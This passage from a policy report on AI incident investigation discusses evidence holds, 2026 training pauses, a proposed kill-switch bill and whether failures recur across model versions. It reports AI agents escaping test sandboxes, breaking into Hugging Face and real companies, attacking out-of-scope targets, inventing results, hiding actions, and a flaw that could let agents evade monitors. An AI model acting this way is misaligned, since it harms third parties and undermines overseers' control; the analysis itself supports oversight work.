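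At the pace of releases since GPT-5, OpenAI will have issued about five more versions after Astra by July 2027. A final report published then would come too late to affect Astra's release or testing. It could still explain why the company's staff let the tests go on after 27 June, and whether the company's incentives contributed. The Congress that convenes in January 2027 will be in its first year, so it would have time to use the findings in drafting a law on investigations or the security of tests.

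The May 2028 report would come after about ten more versions. If findings about a developer stay accurate for two to five years, as estimated earlier, parts of the report would still be accurate, though OpenAI has already started to rewrite its incident procedures. The report would be too late for most of the decisions that the incident has prompted. It would also require someone to have kept the evidence for 22 months. OpenAI has preserved the main model's weights in restricted storage but has not committed in its own report to keeping them that long.

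### What a standing team would need

METR wants investigations of this kind to become routine and, The Decoder reports, has asked AI companies to log incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead the work or at least review it thoroughly. They would look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

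Before its own staff had finished investigating the Hugging Face case, METR listed the access small teams would need to investigate within weeks. The list is therefore a fair standard for judging the access its staff got.

| What METR asks for | What the investigators had in this case |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to read records; the main model was locked away |
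| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90% of the activity on the board, obtained on the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| An assessment of the planned fixes | Outside the agreed scope |

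A standing team could close some of these gaps with an agreement, written in advance, that gives it the right to receive all records matching a search it specifies within a few days. With such an agreement, the team could have started on 21 July and, at the same pace, published by 18 August, 16 days before Astra. The actual investigation also waited about a week for OpenAI's comments on drafts, and five days passed between the last exchange and publication. A 48-hour deadline for comments, and freedom to publish without waiting for the company's own report, would save perhaps another week.

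Giving investigators access to the model is harder. OpenAI had good reason to restrict access after what its agents had just done, and said that its own researchers couldn't use the model either. An evidence hold that only preserves the weights would not have helped the investigators in August, because they would have needed the developer to run the model for them in a secure setting with no outside connections. Building such a facility could easily take longer than the investigation, so it would have to exist already.

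Editorial control also matters. Developers have a legitimate interest in protecting trade secrets, and detailed accounts of an attack can help other attackers, but the team could make the final decision on redactions after hearing the developer's objections. The team would also have to choose its own dates and questions. Otherwise developers will tend to let it examine their models' conduct but not their own.

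None of this helps if a developer refuses to cooperate. OpenAI cooperated after a public embarrassment that involved a well-known victim and heavy press coverage. A company whose agents did the same thing unnoticed would be under much less pressure. The AI Incident Reporting Act's subpoena power does not give outside researchers access. A public team would need its own subpoena power, or a law requiring developers to cooperate as a condition of running such tests.

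Computing for ten cases a year would also cost $4 million, at about $400,000 a case, excluding salaries. If the developers kept supplying this computing as free credits, the team would depend on the companies it investigated, and it would keep using their models to read evidence about those same models. Using a rival company's model would avoid the second problem, but few developers would let their most confidential logs pass through a competitor's servers. The best compromise is probably an open-weight model running on the team's own machines, even if it reads the logs less well.

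## The view that the release should wait for the findings

A small team that reports within four weeks of starting work still has to keep up with a developer that releases a new model about every eight weeks. The developer can help by preserving the failed model and its records so that investigators can study them later, or by pausing training or releases until investigators know more. Preserving the evidence costs little and can continue for years, but a pause is expensive, and the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 lasted only weeks.

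### What an evidence hold has to keep

Investigating a model's behavior requires keeping its system prompt and supporting software as well as its weights. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test, built after the July break-in, that measures how often a model attacks computer infrastructure during a hacking exercise. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI added the system prompt and supporting software that ChatGPT uses. An investigator with the right weights but the wrong prompt might run the model for a week and conclude that it was harmless.

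Ezell and colleagues give the most detailed account of what to keep. The first two columns below condense their list. The periods are estimates based on how long NTSB investigations take.

| What to keep | Why investigators need it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the exact version | To run the model that failed | Until the final report |
| System prompt and scaffolding | To recreate the conditions of the failure | Until the final report |
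| Tools, with their versions, permissions and state before and after the failure | To see what the agent could reach and what it changed | Until the final report |
| Sampling settings, such as the random seed and the temperature (how much chance affects the model's choice of words) | To repeat the same run and not merely a similar one | Until the final report |
| Logs of inputs, outputs and actions, with times and identifiers | To establish what happened in what order | 90 days for all agents; until the final report after an incident |
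| The model's written reasoning | To see what it recorded about its aims | Same as the logs |
| Change logs | To find which update introduced the fault | Until the final report |

Waiting for the final report would take 12 to 27 months at the NTSB's recent pace. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer, so investigators need to check it against the log of the model's actions.

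The 90-day period for ordinary logs is based on the July case. An agent left the first note on OpenAI's improvised message board on 12 May, and OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, 69 days later. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. That policy didn't apply to OpenAI's internal tests, but if OpenAI had kept its test logs for only 30 days, it would have lost the first five weeks of records before it knew what to look for.

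Repairs can also destroy evidence. OpenAI's security team rebuilt the compromised server in early July, which wiped the message board. OpenAI can still quote what the agent wrote in its reasoning on 12 May, so some records survived elsewhere. But a duty to preserve evidence that began only when outside investigators arrived at the end of July would have started about three weeks too late to save the original server. The duty should begin when the company's own staff open an incident, and their first task should be to copy the affected machines.

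Some logs never exist because OpenAI and Anthropic both let approved customers sign agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who qualifies, and keeping logs for longer when agents handle money or have access to users' accounts. Customers such as hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want nothing stored, so some failures will probably remain impossible to reconstruct.

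### What developers have promised to keep

Anthropic has made the clearest promise to preserve model weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, it said it would keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses significantly in-house, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. Its reasons included research on older models, users' attachment to them and the possible interests of the models themselves. Accident investigation was not the purpose, but the pledge easily covers the 27 months a slow board might need.

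The pledge may not cover an experimental model that the company uses briefly in a few tests, which is roughly the kind of model that did most of the damage in July. It also gives outsiders no right to run the preserved weights. Anthropic explained in the same document that it retires models because the cost of serving them grows roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, so a hold is expensive mainly when someone has to get an old model working again.

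In its report on the break-in, OpenAI lists quarantining the weights of the main July model as one of its responses, but doesn't commit to keeping them until an investigation ends.

Current law gives this view little support. The EU's duty not to alter a system before the authorities can examine it applies to high-risk systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover an unreleased internal model.

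### The pauses of 2026

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its most capable models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then checked each workload before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. During the two-week pause, it strengthened its research environments, tested them with its own attacks and extended its monitoring.

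OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer, saying it first wanted evidence from smaller runs about how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). METR and Redwood had published their report two days earlier, and OpenAI had been reading their drafts since 1 August, so their findings may have influenced the decision. But the conditions OpenAI announced did not include outside review.

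Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes another decision that a company made itself, to halt outside cybersecurity evaluations and to pause its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's next pause began on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI also said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a weaker assurance than saying there was no route.

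OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but did not describe the tests publicly until 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood had published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year, which found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

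In the last case, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

| Pause | Length | What ended it, or would end it | Part played by an outside finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, training of models intended for release | 2 weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring | None among OpenAI's stated reasons |
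| OpenAI, largest planned run | Until 28 August | Evidence from smaller runs | Possible influence, but not a condition |
| Anthropic, higher-risk training environments | Several weeks | Anthropic's own decision | None reported |
| OpenAI, most capable models | 11 days | OpenAI's own attacks on its systems, then repairs | None reported; outside results came out three weeks later |
| OpenAI, release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended when reported | Presumably a version that stays within its scope | None reported |

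Most of these pauses were too short for an outside investigation. METR and Redwood needed 28 days after agreeing terms in July, more than twice the length of the September pause. Only the hold on the largest run might have been long enough. If OpenAI imposed it on 20 July, it lasted 39 days, close to the 41 days the NTSB took to publish its preliminary report on the Washington collision.

How reasonable this view is depends largely on the length of the wait. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has averaged 56 days between versions, so waiting 41 days for a preliminary report would take about three-quarters of a release interval, while waiting twelve months for a final report would take six and a half intervals. A developer could survive the shorter wait but would be unlikely to agree to the longer one unless its rivals had to wait as well.

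### How grounding an aircraft differs

The usual precedent for a pause is the grounding of an aircraft type. Aviation regulators ground aircraft quickly and on little evidence, but they rarely wait for the investigation's final report before letting them fly again.

The FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the crash near Addis Ababa, and let it fly again in November 2020, after approving new flight-control software and pilot training. Ethiopia published its final report on the crash more than two years later. After a door plug blew out of a 737-9 in January 2024, the FAA grounded the affected planes the next day. Eighteen days later it approved an inspection process for returning them to service, before the NTSB had published its preliminary report.

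The Boeing 787 may be the closest parallel to AI, because nobody fully understood the fault. In January 2013, batteries failed on two aircraft within ten days and the FAA grounded the 787. In April it approved a redesign that would contain any further battery fire. The NTSB did not publish its report on the first fire until late 2014.

In all three cases, the aircraft stayed grounded until the regulator had checked a remedy. OpenAI's response to the July break-in resembles the 787 redesign because much of it is stronger isolation and closer monitoring, which should limit the damage even if a model still misbehaves. But Boeing needed the FAA's approval before the aircraft could fly, while OpenAI approved its own remedy. OpenAI now promises clearer internal rules about who can stop a training run and who can approve restarting it, but its own staff would still make both decisions.

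A grounding removes the aircraft type that failed from service, whereas OpenAI mostly stopped work on its next models. It said that the July events had not affected the availability of its products, although GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The hundredfold difference in OpenAI's test is a reasonable defence for keeping the model available, though nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the measurement. A grounding also works only where someone can reach every copy, and no regulator can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them for anyone to download.

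### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill in Congress would give the US government something closer to the FAA's power. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July 2026. The draft text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, shut out particular users or shut the system down. It would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them. Companies would have 15 days to report a covered incident.

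The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, could then order a proportionate response. An incident would count if the system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down, hid its actions or abilities from monitoring, or escaped control. Unintended conduct would also count if it killed at least ten people or did $100 million of damage. These triggers would apply much earlier than the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to suspend a model.

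A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, that would count as a refusal, and the company could go to a federal appeals court.

The bill would also require a company under an order to preserve some evidence, namely the model's weights and its "telemetry", a word the draft doesn't define. A company that failed to do so could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes this duty as covering forensic records, which is broader than the draft's wording. The draft doesn't mention the system prompt, the tool settings or the sampling settings, or set how long a company must keep anything. The duty also begins only with an order, which could come weeks after the failure.

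On the view that a release should wait for findings, the draft's larger omission is that it sets no condition for lifting an order. The Secretary could investigate, and would have to verify that the company had obeyed and then report to Congress on the reasons for the order, but nobody would have to find out why the model failed. Under the text, a Secretary could lift an order the next day or leave it in place for years.

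The bill might not have applied in July, since it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the whole break-in happened during a test. But the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the agents had plainly left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast treats the question as open. The drafters could settle it by adding that an incident stops being a test once it affects a third party.

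The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on 18 November, wants a vote before the current Congress ends. If he has to start again in January, he will be part of the leadership that sets the majority's agenda.

### Cost, competitors and who decides

OpenAI says that tightening its research environments brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but the only figure it gives is for monitoring, which it estimates uses computing equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored. Monitoring would still need that computing after any pause. OpenAI made its pause less disruptive by letting workloads resume one at a time, starting with safety research, and a government order could work the same way.

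Shutting down a model already in use would disrupt customers more than a training pause. The Kill Switch Act would have the Secretary consider requiring companies to be able to move essential operations to a backup or an earlier version, and to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Companies can fall back to an earlier version only if the developer can still run it, so preserving old models would make a pause less disruptive as well as help investigators. Customers abroad have a further worry. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reports that other governments were already wary after the White House abruptly restricted new model releases, and that, according to Reuters, Secretary of State Marco Rubio had told diplomats to push back on talk of an American kill switch.

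Competition is probably the more influential objection. Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, told a conference on 8 October that "China's not going to stop", and that a global pause would be hard to enforce. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Lieu also rejected a general slowdown, yet both men supported a kill switch. They rightly distinguish slowing an industry from stopping one system that has failed. A general pause makes every developer wait because of what might happen, while a hold after an incident delays one company for a limited time.

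A six-week wait would still hurt that company, because a model spends a median of seven weeks at the top of the Epoch index. Anthropic changed its own policy partly for this reason. Until February 2026 it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective on 24 February, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Six months later it paused some of its training anyway. Companies seem willing to accept short, partial pauses that they control, but not to promise long ones while rivals continue.

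On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). President Trump dismissed the idea two days later. A US law that imposed the same hold on any developer after the same kind of incident would remove the disadvantage of waiting relative to American competitors, but not relative to Chinese ones.

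The objection that developers decide their own pauses is harder to answer. Self-imposed pauses start quickly, because OpenAI could stop its agents the day it understood what they had done, whereas a Secretary would first have to learn of the incident, consult two other officials and conclude that it met the definition. The September tests also show that a company can find serious faults in its own systems when it tries. But the company that loses money each day of a pause also judges when the danger has passed. METR and Redwood could have checked OpenAI's repairs before training resumed on 1 October, which might have delayed it by a week or two.

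If a release depended on a safety board's findings, the board's report could hold up a product worth billions, so developers would involve more lawyers and answer less frankly than companies do in NTSB investigations. They would also have a reason not to look hard for failures that might trigger a hold. Aviation avoids much of this because the FAA grounds aircraft and lets them fly again, while the NTSB supplies facts that the FAA may use. An AI regulator could order a hold that expires after 45 days unless the regulator publishes reasons to renew it. That would leave enough time for a preliminary report and give the developer a known limit on the delay that cooperation could cause.

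## Whether failures found in one model recur in the next

Delaying a release is justified only if the next model would probably have the same fault. If the successor doesn't have it, the delay protects nobody, and a report on the older model is mostly of historical interest. Much of the dispute about timing therefore depends on how likely a cause found in one model is to be present in its successor.

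Causes are harder to trace from one model to the next than failures are. A developer might add a filter that stops a model from attacking outside systems but keep the training that encouraged the attacks, so the cause would remain after the failure disappeared. A later model could also fail in the same way for a new reason. Outsiders can usually see only whether the same kind of failure recurs in a later model or at another developer, and have to infer the cause.

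### What the answer would decide

Suppose a cause survives each release with probability p, and a developer releases a model every two months, which is close to OpenAI's recent average of 56 days. After T months the developer has made T/2 releases, so the chance that the cause is still present is p^(T/2). The table applies this formula to the 44 days that METR and Redwood needed after the Hugging Face break-in, the twelve months that the NTSB spent on the Washington collision, and the average of about 22 months that NTSB investigations took in 2020. The values of p are illustrative.

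| Chance of surviving one release (p) | Still present after 44 days | After 12 months | After 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.016 | 0.0005 |

If p, the chance that a failure in one model recurs in the next, is 0.9, a board that reports after a year has a slightly better than even chance of describing a problem that still exists. If p is 0.5, the chance is one in 64. A team that reports in 44 days would do reasonably well in either case. For an even chance, p has to be about 0.89 for a twelve-month report and about 0.94 for a 22-month report.

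Using a single p for every cause makes slow reports look less useful than they probably are, because some causes will be much more persistent than others. If half of all causes had a p of 0.9 and half had 0.5, the average would be 0.7, and the table would give a one-year survival rate of 12%. The actual rate would be 27%, with nearly all the surviving causes coming from the more persistent half. After 22 months it would be 16%, not 2%. A board that could recognise the persistent causes early could reserve its long investigations for them and leave the others to a rapid-response team.

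Speakers at a House Oversight Committee hearing on 2 December 2026 argued from different values of p without stating them. The Missouri Republican Eric Burlison asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to write and the technology "will probably look entirely different by the time it goes into effect". Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit, said that the year's AI break-ins "trace back to human decisions" about how people designed, started and supervised the tests, as Johnson reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026). Both men would rather use existing law than write new rules. But Burlison's argument depends on a low p, and if Chilson is right about the causes, p could be high, since a company can replace its model without changing how it runs tests.

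### The break-ins of 2026

Most of the evidence comes from cases in 2026 in which models reached outside systems without permission. Several happened during "capture the flag" tests, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a security company, ran such tests for four of the developers involved. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran another.

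Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). OpenAI (2026) described two sets of outside tests on 4 August, and Meta followed a day later, according to Griffin and Metz in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Google confirmed its cases only in September, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*.

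| Date | Developer | Model | Who ran the test | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Irregular | A misconfiguration gave internet access, though the prompt said there was none |
| May 2026 | Google | A Gemini model, not the newest | Irregular | Accidental internet access; the fictional target had a real company's name |
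| June and July 2026 | OpenAI | An unreleased research model and, in July, GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Agents got out of isolated tests, in July through a previously unknown software flaw |
| 25 to 28 July 2026 | OpenAI and another developer | GPT-5.6 Sol and the other developer's models | AISI | Deliberate internet access; the instructions did not say how agents could use it |
| Disclosed 4 August 2026 | OpenAI | Not named | Irregular | A misconfiguration gave internet access; the target's name matched a real domain |
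| Disclosed 5 August 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | Irregular | A misconfiguration gave internet access |
| 20 September 2026 | OpenAI | A research model | OpenAI | A configuration error gave limited internet access |

The list is probably incomplete. In late September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

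Five of the seven rows involve internet access that the testers had not intended, but four of them describe what Irregular considers a single fault. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular writes that the later disclosures concern the same underlying issue as Anthropic's and "are not materially separate incidents". Counting them as four recurrences would overstate how often such faults arise independently. Only the September error at OpenAI is clearly a second case, and it came after OpenAI had spent two weeks in August strengthening its research environments.

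Unclear limits also appear in more than one set of tests. Anthropic's prompt did not restrict where the model could look for the hidden information, and AISI's did not explain what agents could do with their internet connection. In both sets of tests, and in OpenAI's own test in July, testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Because this is deliberate, it will presumably continue with every new model.

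Irregular's and Anthropic's accounts don't fully agree. Irregular traces the problem to one evaluation scenario, in which a company name its engineers invented matched a little-known real domain. Anthropic says that each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one depended on the matching name. So the open connection seems to have affected more than the scenario Irregular emphasises.

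It is also unclear whether the fault was technical. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and a source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically have internet access. An engineer can correct a wrong setting in a day, but the same failure can happen with another contractor if nobody is sure whose job it is to check the setting.

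The fault lasted from at least April until late July, and models from four developers ran into it. Anthropic's three models were of different ages, and replacing one with another did not close the open connection. The fault ended because people looked for it. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The formula measures time by model releases, which is wrong for a cause like this, because the chance to remove it comes when somebody inspects the test.

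### How the models reacted

The Irregular cases also hint at how behaviour changes between versions of a model, because several models encountered the same fault. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of Anthropic's three, recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether its actions might affect the real internet, but wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. The internal research model, the newest, worked out late in its run that its target was real and stopped. Google told the Wall Street Journal that its Gemini model also stopped once it recognised real companies, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*.

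Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warns that the incidents were not a controlled comparison. There were only six runs, and the models saw different evidence. Opus 4.7 had found a company with exactly the name it was told to attack, which made it easier to assume that the company belonged in the exercise, whereas the research model had found a computer in an account unconnected with the task. The newer model may have had better judgement, or it may just have had a clearer clue.

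Irregular draws almost no conclusions about the models. It says the real domain lacked several common protections, so most frontier models could easily have broken into it. That is a fair point about ability, but it doesn't explain why some models stopped and others carried on. Irregular and the developers also have an interest in blaming the setup rather than the models.

### The same test on successive models

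Repeating one test on each new model is a much better way to look for recurrence. AISI did this in simulation with three OpenAI models, measuring how often each completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 never did so, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so vague instructions can't be the whole explanation.

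The behaviour therefore persisted after the release of Astra and became more than four times as frequent. The formula treats a cause as either present or absent, so it cannot represent one that gets worse.

It is much harder to say whether the underlying cause was the same in both models. A model must both attempt an attack and have the skill to complete it, and Astra is far more capable. In AISI's hardest simulated network exercise, run with the internet disconnected, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of the runs that reached the end and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Perhaps GPT-5.5 was just as willing as its successors to go out of bounds but lacked the skill to finish. Counting attempts as well as completed attacks would help to separate differences in willingness from differences in skill.

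Another limitation AISI names is that a model may behave differently when it notices signs of a simulation. AISI had also switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity in its products. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks Astra could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

In its safety documentation for Astra, however, OpenAI describes the model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. It bases this partly on a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks drawn from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra produced 34 flags at the more serious levels (about 6 per 10,000 tasks) and GPT-5.6 Sol produced 73 (about 13 per 10,000). OpenAI also found Astra significantly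 less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions when browsing or using a workplace computer.

Both results could easily be right. OpenAI simulated ordinary work, in which serious misbehaviour is rare, while AISI gave the models a hacking task with their filters off. OpenAI's own figures are mixed, since Socket notes that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials even as its total fell. A successor can be better on average but worse in one respect, so a single p for "misbehaviour" would not mean much, and investigators would need an estimate for each kind of cause. AISI was also more independent, because OpenAI was judging its own product shortly before selling it.

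Evidence on safeguards covers a longer period. AISI's staff try to find general ways around each model's safety rules, and the time they needed rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Yet every system they tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). For the general finding that a model's safeguards can fail, p has been close to 1. A report on one specific bypass could go out of date much sooner, because developers test for the bypasses they know. OpenAI says it checked Astra against bypasses that testers had found in earlier rounds.

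METR's report of May 2026 shows that failures also recur across companies. Its 44 incidents came from agents at several major developers and included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to hide what the agent had done. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models. The likely causes of similar failures in separately trained models include methods that all the companies use, and one developer's next release will not remove those. But the report covers incidents from one period and does not follow faults from one model version to the next, so it is better evidence of how widespread the failures are than of how long they last.

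### Failures that ended with one version or one test

The clearest example of a failure tied to a single version is the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within a week. Even a 44-day investigation would have reported more than a month after the withdrawal.

The withdrawal doesn't provide a value for p, however, because OpenAI went back to an older version. Users' experience in the following days therefore doesn't show whether a true successor would have had the same fault. Learning whether the cause survived would have required measuring flattery in the next few updates with the same questions.

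Irregular also corrected its fault. It disabled the affected evaluation and reviewed its logs, and by early August it had cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It does not plan to restore access until it has a new containment method. A final report published in the summer of 2027 would describe a misconfiguration that Irregular had fixed before the public heard of it.

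AISI also had problems with containment in July. Its *Incident Report* says agents in a routine test took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". OpenAI's account of the same test lists 19 events and attributes two of them to GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's staff noticed unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained.

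When AISI later ran its hardest network exercise on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, internet access was off, so the July problem could not recur. But another misconfiguration gave the models more access to the internal systems than the researchers intended. Those systems were simulated and isolated, so nobody outside was harmed.

The size of p depends heavily on how broadly an investigator describes the cause. "Irregular's machines could reach the internet" stopped being true in the summer of 2026, while "testers misjudge what their own test environments allow" was true of Irregular in April, OpenAI in September and AISI after that. The broader description lasts longer but is less useful to an engineer, as with the finding of an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber. A requirement that a named person confirm a test's actual network access before each run is specific enough to check and would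 have applied in all three cases.

### Data that would estimate p

To estimate p, researchers would start with a list of established causes and the version in which investigators found each one. They would then check each later version from the same developer for the same cause. The estimate is the number of causes that survived a release divided by the number checked. The sample would have to be large. If they made 44 such checks and found the cause still present in about 90% of them, p could plausibly lie between 0.81 and 0.99. The chance that a cause survives twelve months would then lie between 0.28 and 0.94, which is too wide a range to be of much use.

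With 400 checks, the twelve-month range would narrow to between 0.44 and 0.64. Researchers could get 400 by checking 100 causes in four successor models each, which would take about eight months at OpenAI's release pace. Both ranges assume that the checks are independent, but four checks on the same cause are not, so the real uncertainty would be larger.

Public incident databases can't supply this list. Richards and colleagues warn that the AI Incident Database has heavy sampling bias and few company responses. Its editors have considered asking specialists to suggest technical causes where companies had given none, but no incident had such a label when Richards and colleagues studied the database. Some incidents never reach it. Google knew of its Gemini cases from the end of July but did not think they required disclosure, because the model had caused no harm and had stopped. Google made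 them public only after the Wall Street Journal contacted it in September.

Developers' own records would be better evidence, particularly because they include the runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports it in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It is very hard to show that a failure this rare is gone. If a successor model still failed at the rate Anthropic found, a test of 5,000 runs would have only a 19% chance of showing the failure even once. Researchers would need about 70,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. Irregular normally has 48 to 72 hours to test a model before release.

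Reviewing transcripts for near misses would give researchers more events to count. They could record how often a model considered going outside its permitted scope, tried to, or stopped on its own, and compare the rates across versions. They would need to keep the tools, instructions and settings constant and be able to rerun older models. Preserved weights would therefore help researchers measure p as well as explain a single incident.

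These counts alone don't identify a cause. To find one, investigators would need the training-data searches and experiments that METR has asked for. If removing certain data made a behaviour disappear from one model, and the developer used the same data for the next, investigators could expect the behaviour in the new model before observing it there. Developers would have to disclose what had changed in training between the two versions. That information is commercially sensitive, but they could give a yes-or-no answer about each known cause to an investigator under a confidentiality agreement.

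AISI based its test of Astra partly on earlier incidents, and says it could scale up the method substantially. Repeating such tests on every major release would be the cheapest way to begin collecting these figures. The tests would miss faults that no earlier model had shown, a gap that AISI calls "an urgent and open technical question". Investigators could still estimate p, because it concerns only known faults.

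## Whether fast findings are accurate

Researchers can count how often a cause recurs only if the first investigation identified it correctly. A team that publishes within six weeks has little time to check its explanation, and other developers may act on it before anyone notices a mistake. In a well-documented cybersecurity case from 2023, Microsoft announced how hackers had probably obtained one of its cryptographic keys, then realised that it had no evidence for a central part of the explanation, and left the announcement uncorrected for six months.

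### How Microsoft explained a stolen key

In May 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government began reading email on Microsoft's servers. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read the email of the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others. The hackers used forged tokens. A token is a digital pass that a mail server accepts as proof that a user has already logged in. Microsoft signs genuine tokens with secret keys, and the hackers had a key that Microsoft had created in 2016.

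Most of what the public knows about the intrusion comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). State Department staff noticed odd access to mailboxes on 15 June and contacted Microsoft the next day. Microsoft assumed at first that the hackers had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent the first two days of its investigation collecting devices from victims, which turned out to be useless. Microsoft had worked out how the hackers were getting in by 27 June, 11 days after the State Department contacted it.

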